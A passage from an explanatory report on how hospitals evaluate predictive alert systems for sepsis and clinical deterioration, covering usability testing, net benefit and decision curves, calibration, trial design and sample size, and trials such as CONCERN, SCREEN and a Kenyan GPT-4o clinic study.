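Clinicians at five hospitals entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts, and for 73% within three hours. The 89% response rate is far above the 6% to 45% at other hospitals, even though clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

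Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so it cannot show what would have happened without TREWS. The groups may also have differed in ways that the records do not capture. A patient with textbook symptoms gets a quick confirmation and the right treatment, while one with vague symptoms may get neither. An overstretched ward may be slow both to confirm alerts and to deliver other care. Prompt confirmation could therefore be partly a sign of good care rather than its cause.

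Duke's Sepsis Watch relies on a rapid response nurse to alert doctors. The model updates its estimates every hour, and a web application lists the patients in the emergency department. The nurse watches the list and telephones the doctor about anyone who needs attention. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how the team designed this workflow while still building the model. The emergency department was a sensible place to start, because nearly 68% of Duke's sepsis cases began within 24 hours of arrival.

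During a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another seven were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. If each patient took 20 minutes, that would be seven hours of work a day, close to a full shift. The trial registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists 32,003 patients in a single group, with nobody assigned to care without the system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, have since tested the model on data from another health system's emergency departments. That helps establish its accuracy, but a hospital that buys the model would need its own nurses to do the work that Duke's nurses do.

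Alerts sent to nurses can easily fail to reach the doctor. At the University of California San Diego, nurses reported telling a doctor or other prescriber about roughly 55% of the cases flagged by a sepsis model, and patients in those cases got antibiotics sooner. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared sepsis deaths before and after the model's introduction and found a drop of 1.9 percentage points.

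RWJBarnabas Health, which runs hospitals in New Jersey, removed that step. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates a score from 31 variables every 15 minutes. A score of 60 or more sends a message straight to the phones of the rapid response team, unless the patient is already in intensive care, is receiving comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that, before this, a committee had checked how often alerts fired at the flagship hospital and adjusted the system because it was too sensitive.

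Thomas Nahass and colleagues (2026) compared 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after the change. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the team was called in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, and that transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

Pennic overstates the evidence in writing that the study "proved" the alerts reduced deaths. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment for risk, so part of the raw fall came from changes in the patients. The adjusted result corresponds to roughly three fewer deaths per 100 high-risk stays, while staff called the team in 12 more stays per 100. If the extra calls were the only cause, about one in four would have saved a life. That would be a remarkably high rate for bedside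 visits, so earlier visits to other patients or changes elsewhere in the hospital probably contributed.

The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls. The study design does not show how much each contributed, or rule out that care was improving anyway. Nursing assessments feed the score, so if trained staff recorded more of them, the group of patients who reached 60 and counted as "high-risk" could also have changed.

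*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, another evaluation of the same index, used a stronger design. It compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold, who should be almost equally ill, although only those above it trigger the response. The alerts were associated with fewer escalations in care. This design largely avoids confounding from other changes over time, but the result applies only to patients near the threshold, and escalation is partly a staff decision.

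This evidence doesn't show which arrangement is best for the hypothetical hospital. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of deployments reported up to May 2025, found the studies too different to combine. Four alerts a day spread over many wards would give each ward nurse too little practice in handling them, so the hospital's best choice is probably to send them to a response nurse, as RWJBarnabas does, with the same exceptions.

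Bayesian Health, the company behind TREWS, had its software in 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals by September 2025 (Cleveland Clinic, 2025). The FDA cleared the company's sepsis device on 30 April 2026 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). Despite this commercial success, a new hospital still has to fit the software into its own clinical work, including deciding who will answer the alerts.

### Trying the alert with its users

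Usability testing shows whether people can use the software as its designers intended. The hospital gives nurses the real phone and screen, sets them realistic tasks and watches what they do, often asking them to think aloud. The tasks should include a false alert, a day-old lactate result and an alert that interrupts other work. Observers record whether the nurse notices the alert, opens the right patient's record and knows what to do next.

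Small tests find common problems but can miss rarer ones. If a button confuses one nurse in five, a test with five nurses has a 67% chance of revealing the problem, and a test with 15 has a 96% chance. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users for the final test of a device. For the invented alert, response nurses and ward doctors would be separate groups. Testing five nurses, fixing what goes wrong and testing five more costs less than finding every fault in one large round.

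Testing in a test room doesn't reproduce working conditions such as night shifts, so the next step is a small evaluation in live care. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, sets out what researchers should report from this stage. They should describe the users and their training, how the system fitted into care, and how often people used it as intended and agreed with it. They should also report errors and malfunctions, any changes made to the system during the study, and how users' performance changed as they gained experience. DECIDE-AI covers reporting and sets no minimum standard for performance, so a vendor who has followed it may still have a poor product. But a buyer can use it to see what a vendor's pilot report leaves out.

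The invented hospital could run the alert for three months on wards that take a fifth of its admissions. That would cover about 500 patients and produce about 75 alerts, 15 of them correct. If staff responded to 80% of the alerts, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell a working process from a broken one. Fifteen true cases are far too few to detect an effect on deaths. The hospital should use the three months to find out why staff missed particular alerts, for instance because the phone was charging or the deputy was at lunch, and fix those causes before it adds more wards.

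## Estimating usefulness before a trial: net benefit

A trial large enough to show whether the alerts help patients is slow and expensive. Before paying for one, the hospital can use old records to estimate whether the alerts would be worth acting on. The usual measure is net benefit, which combines correct and false alerts in a single figure.

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, discrimination and calibration did not directly measure clinical value, and full decision analysis was too unwieldy for regular use.

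### The trade behind a threshold

An alert threshold implies how many needless visits one caught case is worth. The number follows from a short calculation.

Let B be the benefit of responding to a patient who will deteriorate, which is also what the patient loses if staff miss the case. Let H be the harm of responding to a patient who will not. For someone with a risk of p, the expected benefit of a response is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The threshold is the risk at which the two are equal:

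p × B = (1 − p) × H, so H / B = p / (1 − p)

At a threshold of 10%, H / B is 1/9, so a missed case counts as nine times as bad as a needless visit. At 20% it counts as four times as bad, and at 5% as 19 times.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant to help surgeons choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, they would accept up to 19 needless extensive operations for each cancer treated, and at 40%, up to three for every two cancers.

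### Calculating net benefit

The value of a year's alerts is the number of true positives times B, minus the number of false positives times H. Dividing by B and by the number of patients, N, gives:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

The invented model flags 300 patients who deteriorate and 1,200 who do not, out of 10,000. At a threshold of 10%:

net benefit = 0.0300 − 0.1200 × 1/9 = 0.0167

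This is about 17 net true positives per 1,000 patients, which means the alerts are as useful as finding 17 deteriorating patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. The maximum is 50 per 1,000, because only 5% of patients deteriorate. Net benefit is zero if staff respond to nobody. If they respond to every patient, they find all 500 cases but make 9,500 needless visits, so the net benefit is 0.05 − 0.95 × 1/9 = −0.056.

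If the hospital thinks a true case is worth only four false alarms, p is 20% and the same 1,500 alerts have a net benefit of 0.03 − 0.12 × 1/4 = 0. Hoessly (2026) proves in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* that net benefit is above zero exactly when the PPV is higher than the threshold. The invented model's PPV is 20%, so its alerts break even at a threshold of 20%. Hoessly also proves that a model beats responding to everybody exactly when the event rate among unflagged patients is below the threshold. Here that rate is 200 in 8,500, or 2.4%, so the model easily beats responding to everybody at a threshold of 10%.

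### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The threshold determines both which patients the model flags and how heavily false alarms count. The curve for the invented model is above zero at 20% because at that threshold it would flag fewer patients, and a larger share of them would deteriorate.

The next table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients at four points on the curve. It also includes the hospital's existing simple rule, which is based on abnormal vital signs. At every threshold, the rule flags the same 1,000 patients, 220 of whom deteriorate, so only the weight on its false alarms changes.

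| Threshold | Flagged by model | Of whom deteriorate | Model | Current rule | Respond to everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,000 | 470 | 35.7 | 20.4 | 30.6 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 380 | 24.2 | 17.9 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 300 | 16.7 | 13.3 | −55.6 |
| 20% | 500 | 170 | 8.8 | 2.5 | −187.5 |

To use the table, the hospital decides which thresholds are clinically reasonable, say 5% to 20%, and then looks for the option with the highest net benefit in each of those rows. Comparing rows is of little use, since net benefit normally falls as false alarms count for more.

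The comparison with the current rule matters most, because the hospital would otherwise keep using it. At 10%, the model's advantage is 3.3 per 1,000 patients. *Reply to 'Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability'* recommends restating such a difference as a count. Here, that is about 33 more deteriorating patients found each year with no more false alarms.

The software must assess about 300 patients (1 / 0.0033) for each extra net case. That burden is small if the records already hold all the data, but large if each patient would need an extra blood test.

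A model can be accurate and still be little better than a sensible default. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 578 women, 414 of whom had cancer, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman the extensive operation would have had a net benefit of 0.43, because nearly half had cancer and, at this threshold, a needless operation counts only a ninth as much as a missed cancer.

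### How poor calibration causes harm

A model can rank patients well and still do harm, as in the second hospital described at the start, where only 1% of patients deteriorate. The model has the same sensitivity and specificity at every threshold in both hospitals, so its AUROC is also the same. But at a threshold of 10%, it finds 60 true cases and raises about 1,250 false alarms per 10,000 patients in the second hospital. Its net benefit there is 0.006 − 0.125 × 1/9 = −0.008, so the hospital would do better to ignore it.

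Every flagged patient has a predicted risk of at least 10%, yet fewer than 5% of them deteriorate. Lowering the constant in the formula from −4 to about −5.65 would correct this overestimate. An alert would then go off only for patients whose original predicted risk was 37% or more.

Developers can create a similar fault when they train a model on a rare event by copying the records of patients who had the event, or dropping the records of others, until the two groups are equal in size. In the invented hospital, this would multiply every patient's predicted odds by about 19, so a patient with a true risk of 5% would get a prediction of 50%. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the quality of prediction models and the risk of bias in their evaluation, therefore tells assessors to check whether the developers recalibrated the model afterwards. Assessors should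 also check that the evaluation used data with the natural event rate.

Underestimating risk does the most harm at low thresholds, because the model fails to flag patients who need a response. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's predictions by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but the model would then advise against extensive surgery even for women at extremely high risk. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* notes that errors close to the threshold matter most. If the threshold is 10%, predicting 60% for a patient whose true risk is 40% does not change the response.

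ADNEX underestimated risk in the 894 women, who had 23% more cancers than it predicted. It still had a higher net benefit than both defaults at every threshold from 5% to 40%. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, by Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, implies that beating the defaults is not a reason to leave a model uncorrected, because correcting it might still raise its net benefit substantially.

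When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its sensitivity rose but its percentage of correct classifications fell. A buyer who judged the model by that percentage would have rejected the recalibrated version. The percentage is misleading because it counts a needless operation as heavily as a missed cancer.

Changing the constant is easy, but Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue in *Against reflexive recalibration* for finding the cause of miscalibration before correcting it. The second hospital may have healthier patients, or it may record fewer of its deteriorations. If it is under-recording, lowering the constant would fit the model to incomplete records and cause it to miss real deteriorations.

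### When staff cannot answer every alert

The calculation so far assumes that somebody responds to every alert. Suppose the response nurse can answer only two a day, or 730 a year, and takes them in the order they arrive. The next table still values a true case at nine false alarms throughout.

| Source of alerts | Alerts a year | Answered | True cases among them | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
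| Model, alerting at 10% | 1,500 | 730 | 146 | 8.1 |
| Current rule | 1,000 | 730 | 161 | 9.7 |
| Model, alerting at 20% | 500 | 500 | 170 | 13.3 |

With this limit, the model at its original alert threshold does worse than the rule it was supposed to replace. Raising the threshold to 20% puts it ahead again, because the nurse no longer visits lower-risk patients. The hospital may therefore have a good reason to set a higher threshold than it would choose based on its view of harm alone.

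In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers use the term "realized net benefit" for the net benefit a model can achieve when resources are limited. One of their examples is a model for admission to intensive care when only three beds are free.

Even these figures are optimistic, because alerts do not arrive evenly. If 500 alerts a year come at random and each needs an answer the same day, a limit of two a day leaves about one in six unanswered. A longer pathway, with several people and a waiting list, is too complicated for a formula, but a computer can simulate it.

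APLUS, a simulation program from Stanford, moves imaginary patients through a care pathway one day at a time. Its *Tutorial (PAD)* applies the program to screening for peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs. The researchers had three models to choose from, with AUROCs of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.81, and interviewed practitioners about how a clinic might use one.

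In one version of the pathway, nurses review each day's predictions together and refer patients to a specialist. They can start with the patients at highest risk or pick at random from everyone above a threshold. In the other version, an alert appears during the visit, but the doctor may not read it. The simulation covers 500 days, with about 35 patients a day drawn from the records of 4,452 real patients. Each simulated patient ends up untreated, on medication or in surgery, and receives a quality-of-life score. The program then calculates how much of the model's possible gain remains under the limits on staff.

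The gain can shrink quickly. In the tutorial's example, doctors read 80% of alerts and order a test after 95% of those they read, and 80% of the patients they refer follow up. Of the flagged patients who need a specialist, 61% remain after these steps, and they compete for six appointments a week. If doctors read only 4% of alerts, as in the worst studies of drug warnings, only 3% would remain. Choosing the model with the best AUROC would then make very little difference.

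*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* applies a similar approach to hospital readmissions. *Beyond predictive metrics*, a plain account of that work, describes a staff member who can take on only the two highest-risk patients each day. The simulation estimates how many readmissions this would prevent and whether the savings would cover the staff member's wages.

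A simulation's results depend on its assumptions. In APLUS's example, doctors ignore alerts at random and the specialist always chooses the best treatment. Real doctors probably ignore more alerts on busy days, and specialists make mistakes. The invented hospital should therefore take its response rates and delays from its own pilot, then vary them to see which changes the result most.

### Objections and replies

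Net benefit depends on a chosen threshold, and Hoessly warns that the result is arbitrary if the choice has no basis in real harms and benefits. That basis cannot come from statistics. Van Calster and colleagues object to the common shortcut of picking the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, because it treats the two as equally important, which is almost never right in medicine.

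The hospital can set the threshold by asking nurses, doctors and patients how many needless visits they would accept to catch one case, or by calculating it from estimated outcomes. In APLUS's example, medication raises the quality-of-life score by 0.05 for a patient with moderate disease and lowers it by 0.05 for someone without the disease. Because the harm equals the benefit, the threshold for giving medication without further tests would be 50%. People will still disagree about the threshold, but this matters only if the best option changes within the range they propose. In the invented hospital, the model beats the current rule at every threshold from 5% to 20%, as long as staff can answer all the alerts.

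A more serious objection is that net benefit counts every flagged true case as a gain, whether or not responding to it helps the patient. If, as before, staff were already acting on 180 of the 300 true cases when the alert arrived, only 120 alerts could change care. The net benefit at 10% then falls to 0.012 − 0.12 × 1/9 = −0.0013, even with no penalty for the duplicate alerts. The hospital can correct for this by counting as benefits only the alerts that could change care, but it cannot tell from old records whether responding to those 120 patients would help them.

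Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. If doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts death, the patient may die and the model will look accurate. Work by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues shows that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after release and still harm patients in this way.

In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of deaths in neurological intensive care, the decision curve suggested a benefit, yet nearly 70% of the patients the model classed as high-risk survived to discharge. Net benefit is then positive only if a wrong prediction of death counts for less than half as much as a correct one. That weighting might be acceptable if the response is closer monitoring, but not if it is withdrawing life support, so the researchers advise against using the threshold to limit treatment.

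Net benefit is also estimated from a sample. For the invented model, the 95% range around 17 per 1,000 is about 13 to 20. If the hospital had tested the model on 1,000 patients instead of 10,000, the range would have been 6 to 28. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) shows how to calculate such ranges, and Hoessly advises reporting them. Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for other measures but not for net benefit, where they say the matter is under debate.

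One argument for the exception is that a hospital has to do something in the meantime, so it should choose the option with the best estimate even if the difference could be due to chance. That is reasonable for a free model that is easy to switch off. For an expensive one, the hospital should ask to see the range of uncertainty around the estimate to judge whether to collect more data first.

Finally, an average can hide a group of patients for whom the model does harm. Suppose 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have just had surgery, which can raise heart rate and lactate without any deterioration. The model flags 500 of them, and 40 deteriorate:

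| Group | Patients | Flagged | Of whom deteriorate | Net benefit per 1,000 at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical | 2,000 | 500 | 40 | −5.6 |
| Other | 8,000 | 1,000 | 260 | 22.2 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 16.7 |

The hospital could switch off the alert for surgical patients or recalibrate it for them. The hospital would find the problem only by calculating net benefit for each group.

### What a validation report should contain

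Van Calster and colleagues compared 32 performance measures. Their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends that every report include the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what researchers should report about a prediction model. Its 27-item checklist covers the measures used to evaluate the model, such as clinical usefulness, and how the developers chose any threshold. It also calls for results with confidence intervals, including results for important patient groups. A paper can meet every item and still describe a useless model, because TRIPOD+AI is a guide to complete reporting, not a tool for judging quality.

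PROBAST+AI is the better tool for that judgement. One of its 18 questions about evaluation is whether the researchers assessed performance appropriately, for example by measuring calibration, discrimination and net benefit. A vendor's report that gives only an AUROC should therefore count as incomplete.

Many reports will not include a decision curve. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, found that decision curves are still uncommon in that field. In one large comparison that included them, machine learning had a modest advantage over the established risk score. If a vendor has no decision curve, the hospital can make its own by running the model on past patients and recording each predicted risk and outcome.

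## Proving an effect on patients

Net benefit counts every correctly flagged patient as a gain, but a patient gains only if the response to the alert helps. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013) tested an early warning system for general medical wards. The system was good at identifying patients in danger, as 10.4% of those it flagged died, compared with 1.2% of the rest. The researchers alerted a nurse about some of the flagged patients but not the others. The alerts did not change how many patients went to intensive care or died.

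### Why accurate predictions may change nothing

A trial of an alert tests the model, its display and the staff's response together. The 2013 study might have had a different result if the same predictions had gone to a doctor with a treatment plan attached. A good result also depends on all three, so a hospital that buys a successful model but shows its output on a little-used screen can't expect the same benefit.

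The invented hospital shows how much of a model's accuracy can disappear before it reaches patients. Suppose that 150 of the 500 patients who deteriorate each year die, and that no other patients do:

| Step | Patients | Deaths expected without the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorate | 500 | 150 |
| Model flags them | 300 | 90 |
| Staff were not already acting | 120 | 36 |
| Staff respond to the alert (80%) | 96 | 29 |

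If earlier care prevents a quarter of those 29 deaths, the alerts save about seven lives a year. A model that finds 60% of deteriorating patients therefore prevents fewer than 5% of the deaths.

The loss at the last step can be even larger if the alert speeds up treatment only slightly. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial at a Thai hospital that tested a sepsis alert with an AUROC of 0.93. The alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time from triage to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The hospital already treated patients quickly, so even an excellent model could improve little.

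A trial that finds no effect can't by itself show which step failed, so researchers should record when each alert appeared, who opened it, when someone reached the bedside and what treatment changed. Running the model silently for the comparison group also helps, by identifying the patients it would have flagged.

### What each design can establish

A trial needs a comparison group, and designs differ mainly in where that group comes from.

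| Design | How the invented hospital would use it | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Compare the year before the alert with the year after | That outcomes changed | Something else may have caused the change |
| Stepped-wedge | Switch on the alert ward by ward, in random order, until every ward has it | An effect of the alert, if the analysis allows correctly for changes over time | Depends on that adjustment |
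| Cluster-randomised | Give ten randomly chosen wards the alert and ten others usual care, over the same period | An effect on whole wards | Few wards, and patients move between them |
| Patient-randomised | Randomly show or hide the alert for each flagged patient | An effect on the individual patient | The same staff treat both groups |

Before-and-after studies are the easiest to run, but their results are also the easiest to misread. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) warn in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that other events at the same time may strongly confound them. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* followed four English hospital groups that introduced sepsis alerts. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell at all four, but only one had a statistically significant fall linked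 to the alerts after adjustment for existing trends and changes in the patients.

Adding comparison wards that never get the alert makes this design stronger. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review, describes an evaluation in which mortality fell after a machine-learning tool was introduced. When the researchers compared this fall with the change in a control group, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out that the tool had no effect.

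Results for kidney injury alerts also differ by study design. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials suggested less benefit and in some cases harm.

In a stepped-wedge trial, most patients without the alert come from the early months and most patients with it from the later ones. Suppose an alert lowers mortality by a tenth on every ward, but an epidemic doubles the underlying death rate from 2% to 4% halfway through the trial. If three-quarters of the patients without the alert arrive in the first half and three-quarters of those with it in the second, the crude death rates are 2.5% without the alert and 3.15% with it. The alert would appear to raise mortality unless the analysts compared wards within the same period.

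Randomising whole wards over the same period avoids this problem, but a patient may fall ill on a ward with the alert and die on one without it. Randomising individual patients gives the best-balanced groups, and records software can do it automatically. But doctors who see alerts for some patients may learn to spot the same problem in others. This contamination makes the two groups more alike and hides part of the effect.

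Randomising individual patients can also hide the harm done by distracting nurses. If 1,200 false alarms a year draw nurses away from other work, patients in both groups get less attention, so comparing the groups won't reveal the harm. A hospital worried about distraction should therefore prefer to randomise wards.

### How large the trial must be

The number of patients needed depends on how common the outcome is and how much the alert changes it. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs approximately:

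patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the death rate without the alert and p₂ is the rate with it. In the invented hospital, seven fewer deaths a year would lower mortality from 1.50% to 1.43%. That difference is only 0.0007, and the formula divides by its square, so each group needs about 460,000 patients.

A trial that randomises wards needs more patients than one that randomises individual patients, because patients on the same ward share staff and routines and so provide less independent information. The multiplier, called the design effect, is 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per ward and the ICC (intracluster correlation) measures how alike outcomes are within a ward. With 500 patients on each ward and an ICC of 0.001, the design effect is about 1.5.

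| Deaths prevented a year, out of 150 | Mortality with the alert | Total patients, randomised individually | Total patients, randomised by ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.75% | 6,200 | 9,300 |
| 30 | 1.20% | 46,000 | 70,000 |
| 15 | 1.35% | 196,000 | 294,000 |
| 7 | 1.43% | 925,000 | 1.4 million |

The hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, so even the smaller trial in the last row would take it 92 years. In a one-year trial with 5,000 patients in each group, it would expect about 75 deaths without the alert and 71 or 72 with it, but chance alone could easily shift that difference by 24 deaths in either direction.

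Restricting the trial to flagged patients helps, because the alert can't directly affect anyone else. Their death rate would be 6.0% without the alert and about 5.5% with it, so the trial would need about 78,000 flagged patients. The hospital would still take 52 years to find that many, so several hospitals have to pool their patients. FindATrial's *UMMS SEPSys sepsis prediction and RESCUE deterioration risk scoring for adult inpatients* describes a stepped-wedge trial that plans to include 150,000 patients at eight sites.

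Researchers can run a smaller trial by choosing a more common outcome, but each alternative has a drawback. An alert can change how quickly a nurse arrives without changing what happens to the patient. A rise in transfers to intensive care could mean that patients are getting worse or that staff are rescuing them earlier. Deaths in hospital can fall because patients go home sooner and die there, which is a reason to count deaths by a fixed date wherever they happen.

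### An accurate alert with a warning about harm

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up alert at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Acute kidney injury is an abrupt loss of kidney function, and doctors often fail to record it. The software applied the fixed rule that defines the condition to blood creatinine results, so the alert was almost always right about who had it.

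When a clinician opened an eligible patient's record, the software enrolled the patient and randomly set whether alerts would be displayed. It enrolled 6,030 patients. The pop-up alert offered a set of tests but no advice specific to the patient. The alerts changed care slightly. For example, 38.4% of patients in the alert group had an intravenous fluid drip ordered within a day, compared with 34.8% in the other group.

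The alerts did not improve outcomes. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% of those in the other group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients (15.6%) in the alert group died, compared with 33 (8.6%) in the other group.

The researchers had planned to compare hospitals but grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data, so they treat the link between alerts and excess deaths as a hypothesis. It is hard to dismiss because the difference was larger than chance would usually produce, adjusting for patients' characteristics reduced but did not remove it, and the death rate without alerts matched those hospitals' rate in earlier years. The researchers looked for a cause in extra fluids, drugs and the number of other alerts, but found none. They suggest that alerts may distract staff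 from more important care or push them into needless action.

Wilson and colleagues enlarged the trial by 20% to allow for contamination. That makes up for a loss of only about 9% of the effect, because detecting half the effect takes four times as many patients. But they found no sign that the effect had weakened over time, so contamination probably doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

The team (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues) then tested a more specific alert in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*. It went to clinicians whose patients were taking drugs that could worsen a kidney injury. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports that clinicians in this trial of more than 5,000 people stopped more of these drugs, and that outcomes improved in one subgroup. The subgroup result needs repeating,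 but telling doctors what to change seems a better design than telling them only that a problem exists. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a pooled analysis of kidney alerts in general, found that they were unlikely to reduce deaths by even 10%.

### Trials that reported fewer deaths

A trial in Taiwan had a better result. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested software that reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warns the doctor if the patient is at high risk of dying. Among the 15,965 patients of 39 doctors, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group died within 90 days, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. Topol noted in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had mortality as its main outcome.

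The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care if their doctors saw the alerts. Both findings would be expected if the alerts worked. But the result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers could not establish exactly how the alerts saved lives. Among high-risk patients, deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. Few treatments have so large an effect, so chance probably exaggerated this part of the benefit.

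CONCERN, an early warning system for hospital deterioration, is closer to the invented model. It looks for signs of worry in nurses' record-keeping, such as extra observations and notes, and shows a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised 74 hospital units and analysed 60,893 stays. NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter, which suggests staff acted earlier.

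That is the most encouraging result for a deterioration alert, but its size is uncertain because of how the researchers counted deaths. The analysis stopped at a patient's first serious event, so it did not count the death of someone who moved to intensive care and died there a week later. By a rough calculation, the units with CONCERN had about 130 fewer deaths and about 60 more transfers to intensive care than the other units' rates would predict. Even if all of those extra transfer patients had later died, more than half of the reduction in deaths would remain.

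The trial also left out patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any serious event. A red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss such an order, which would remove some dying patients from the CONCERN group. Patients moved between units with and without the system, and Rossetti and colleagues assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift.

SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial of sepsis alerts, is harder to interpret. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* describes how 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals switched from silent to visible alerts in random order between October 2019 and July 2021. The alerts used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of patients died in hospital with visible alerts and 3.1% with silent ones, but the adjusted analysis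 found a 15% lower risk of death with visible alerts.

Both figures can be right. The covid-19 pandemic began during the trial, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. The conclusion depends on whether the statistical model allowed properly for the pandemic. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticised the trial's published conclusion for claiming lower mortality without mentioning the crude result or that the claim covered only deaths in hospital. After adjustment, patients in the alert group also had more emergency resuscitation calls, more new dialysis and more *C. difficile* infections. The 15% figure alone is not enough reason for a hospital to adopt a similar alert.

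### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The newest trials test language models that comment on a clinician's work. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial at 16 clinics that Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior doctor to consult. A tool called AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes as they typed, and showed green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones.

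An earlier study at Penda had raised hopes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. All users who answered a survey said the tool improved their care. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) about a sick child whose condition the tool had helped catch: "That's something I would have missed on any other day."

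The trial randomly assigned AI Consult to 52 of 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Researchers telephoned patients after three and 14 days, and doctors who did not know each patient's group judged whether treatment had failed. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, a missed diagnosis, or an unplanned move to emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

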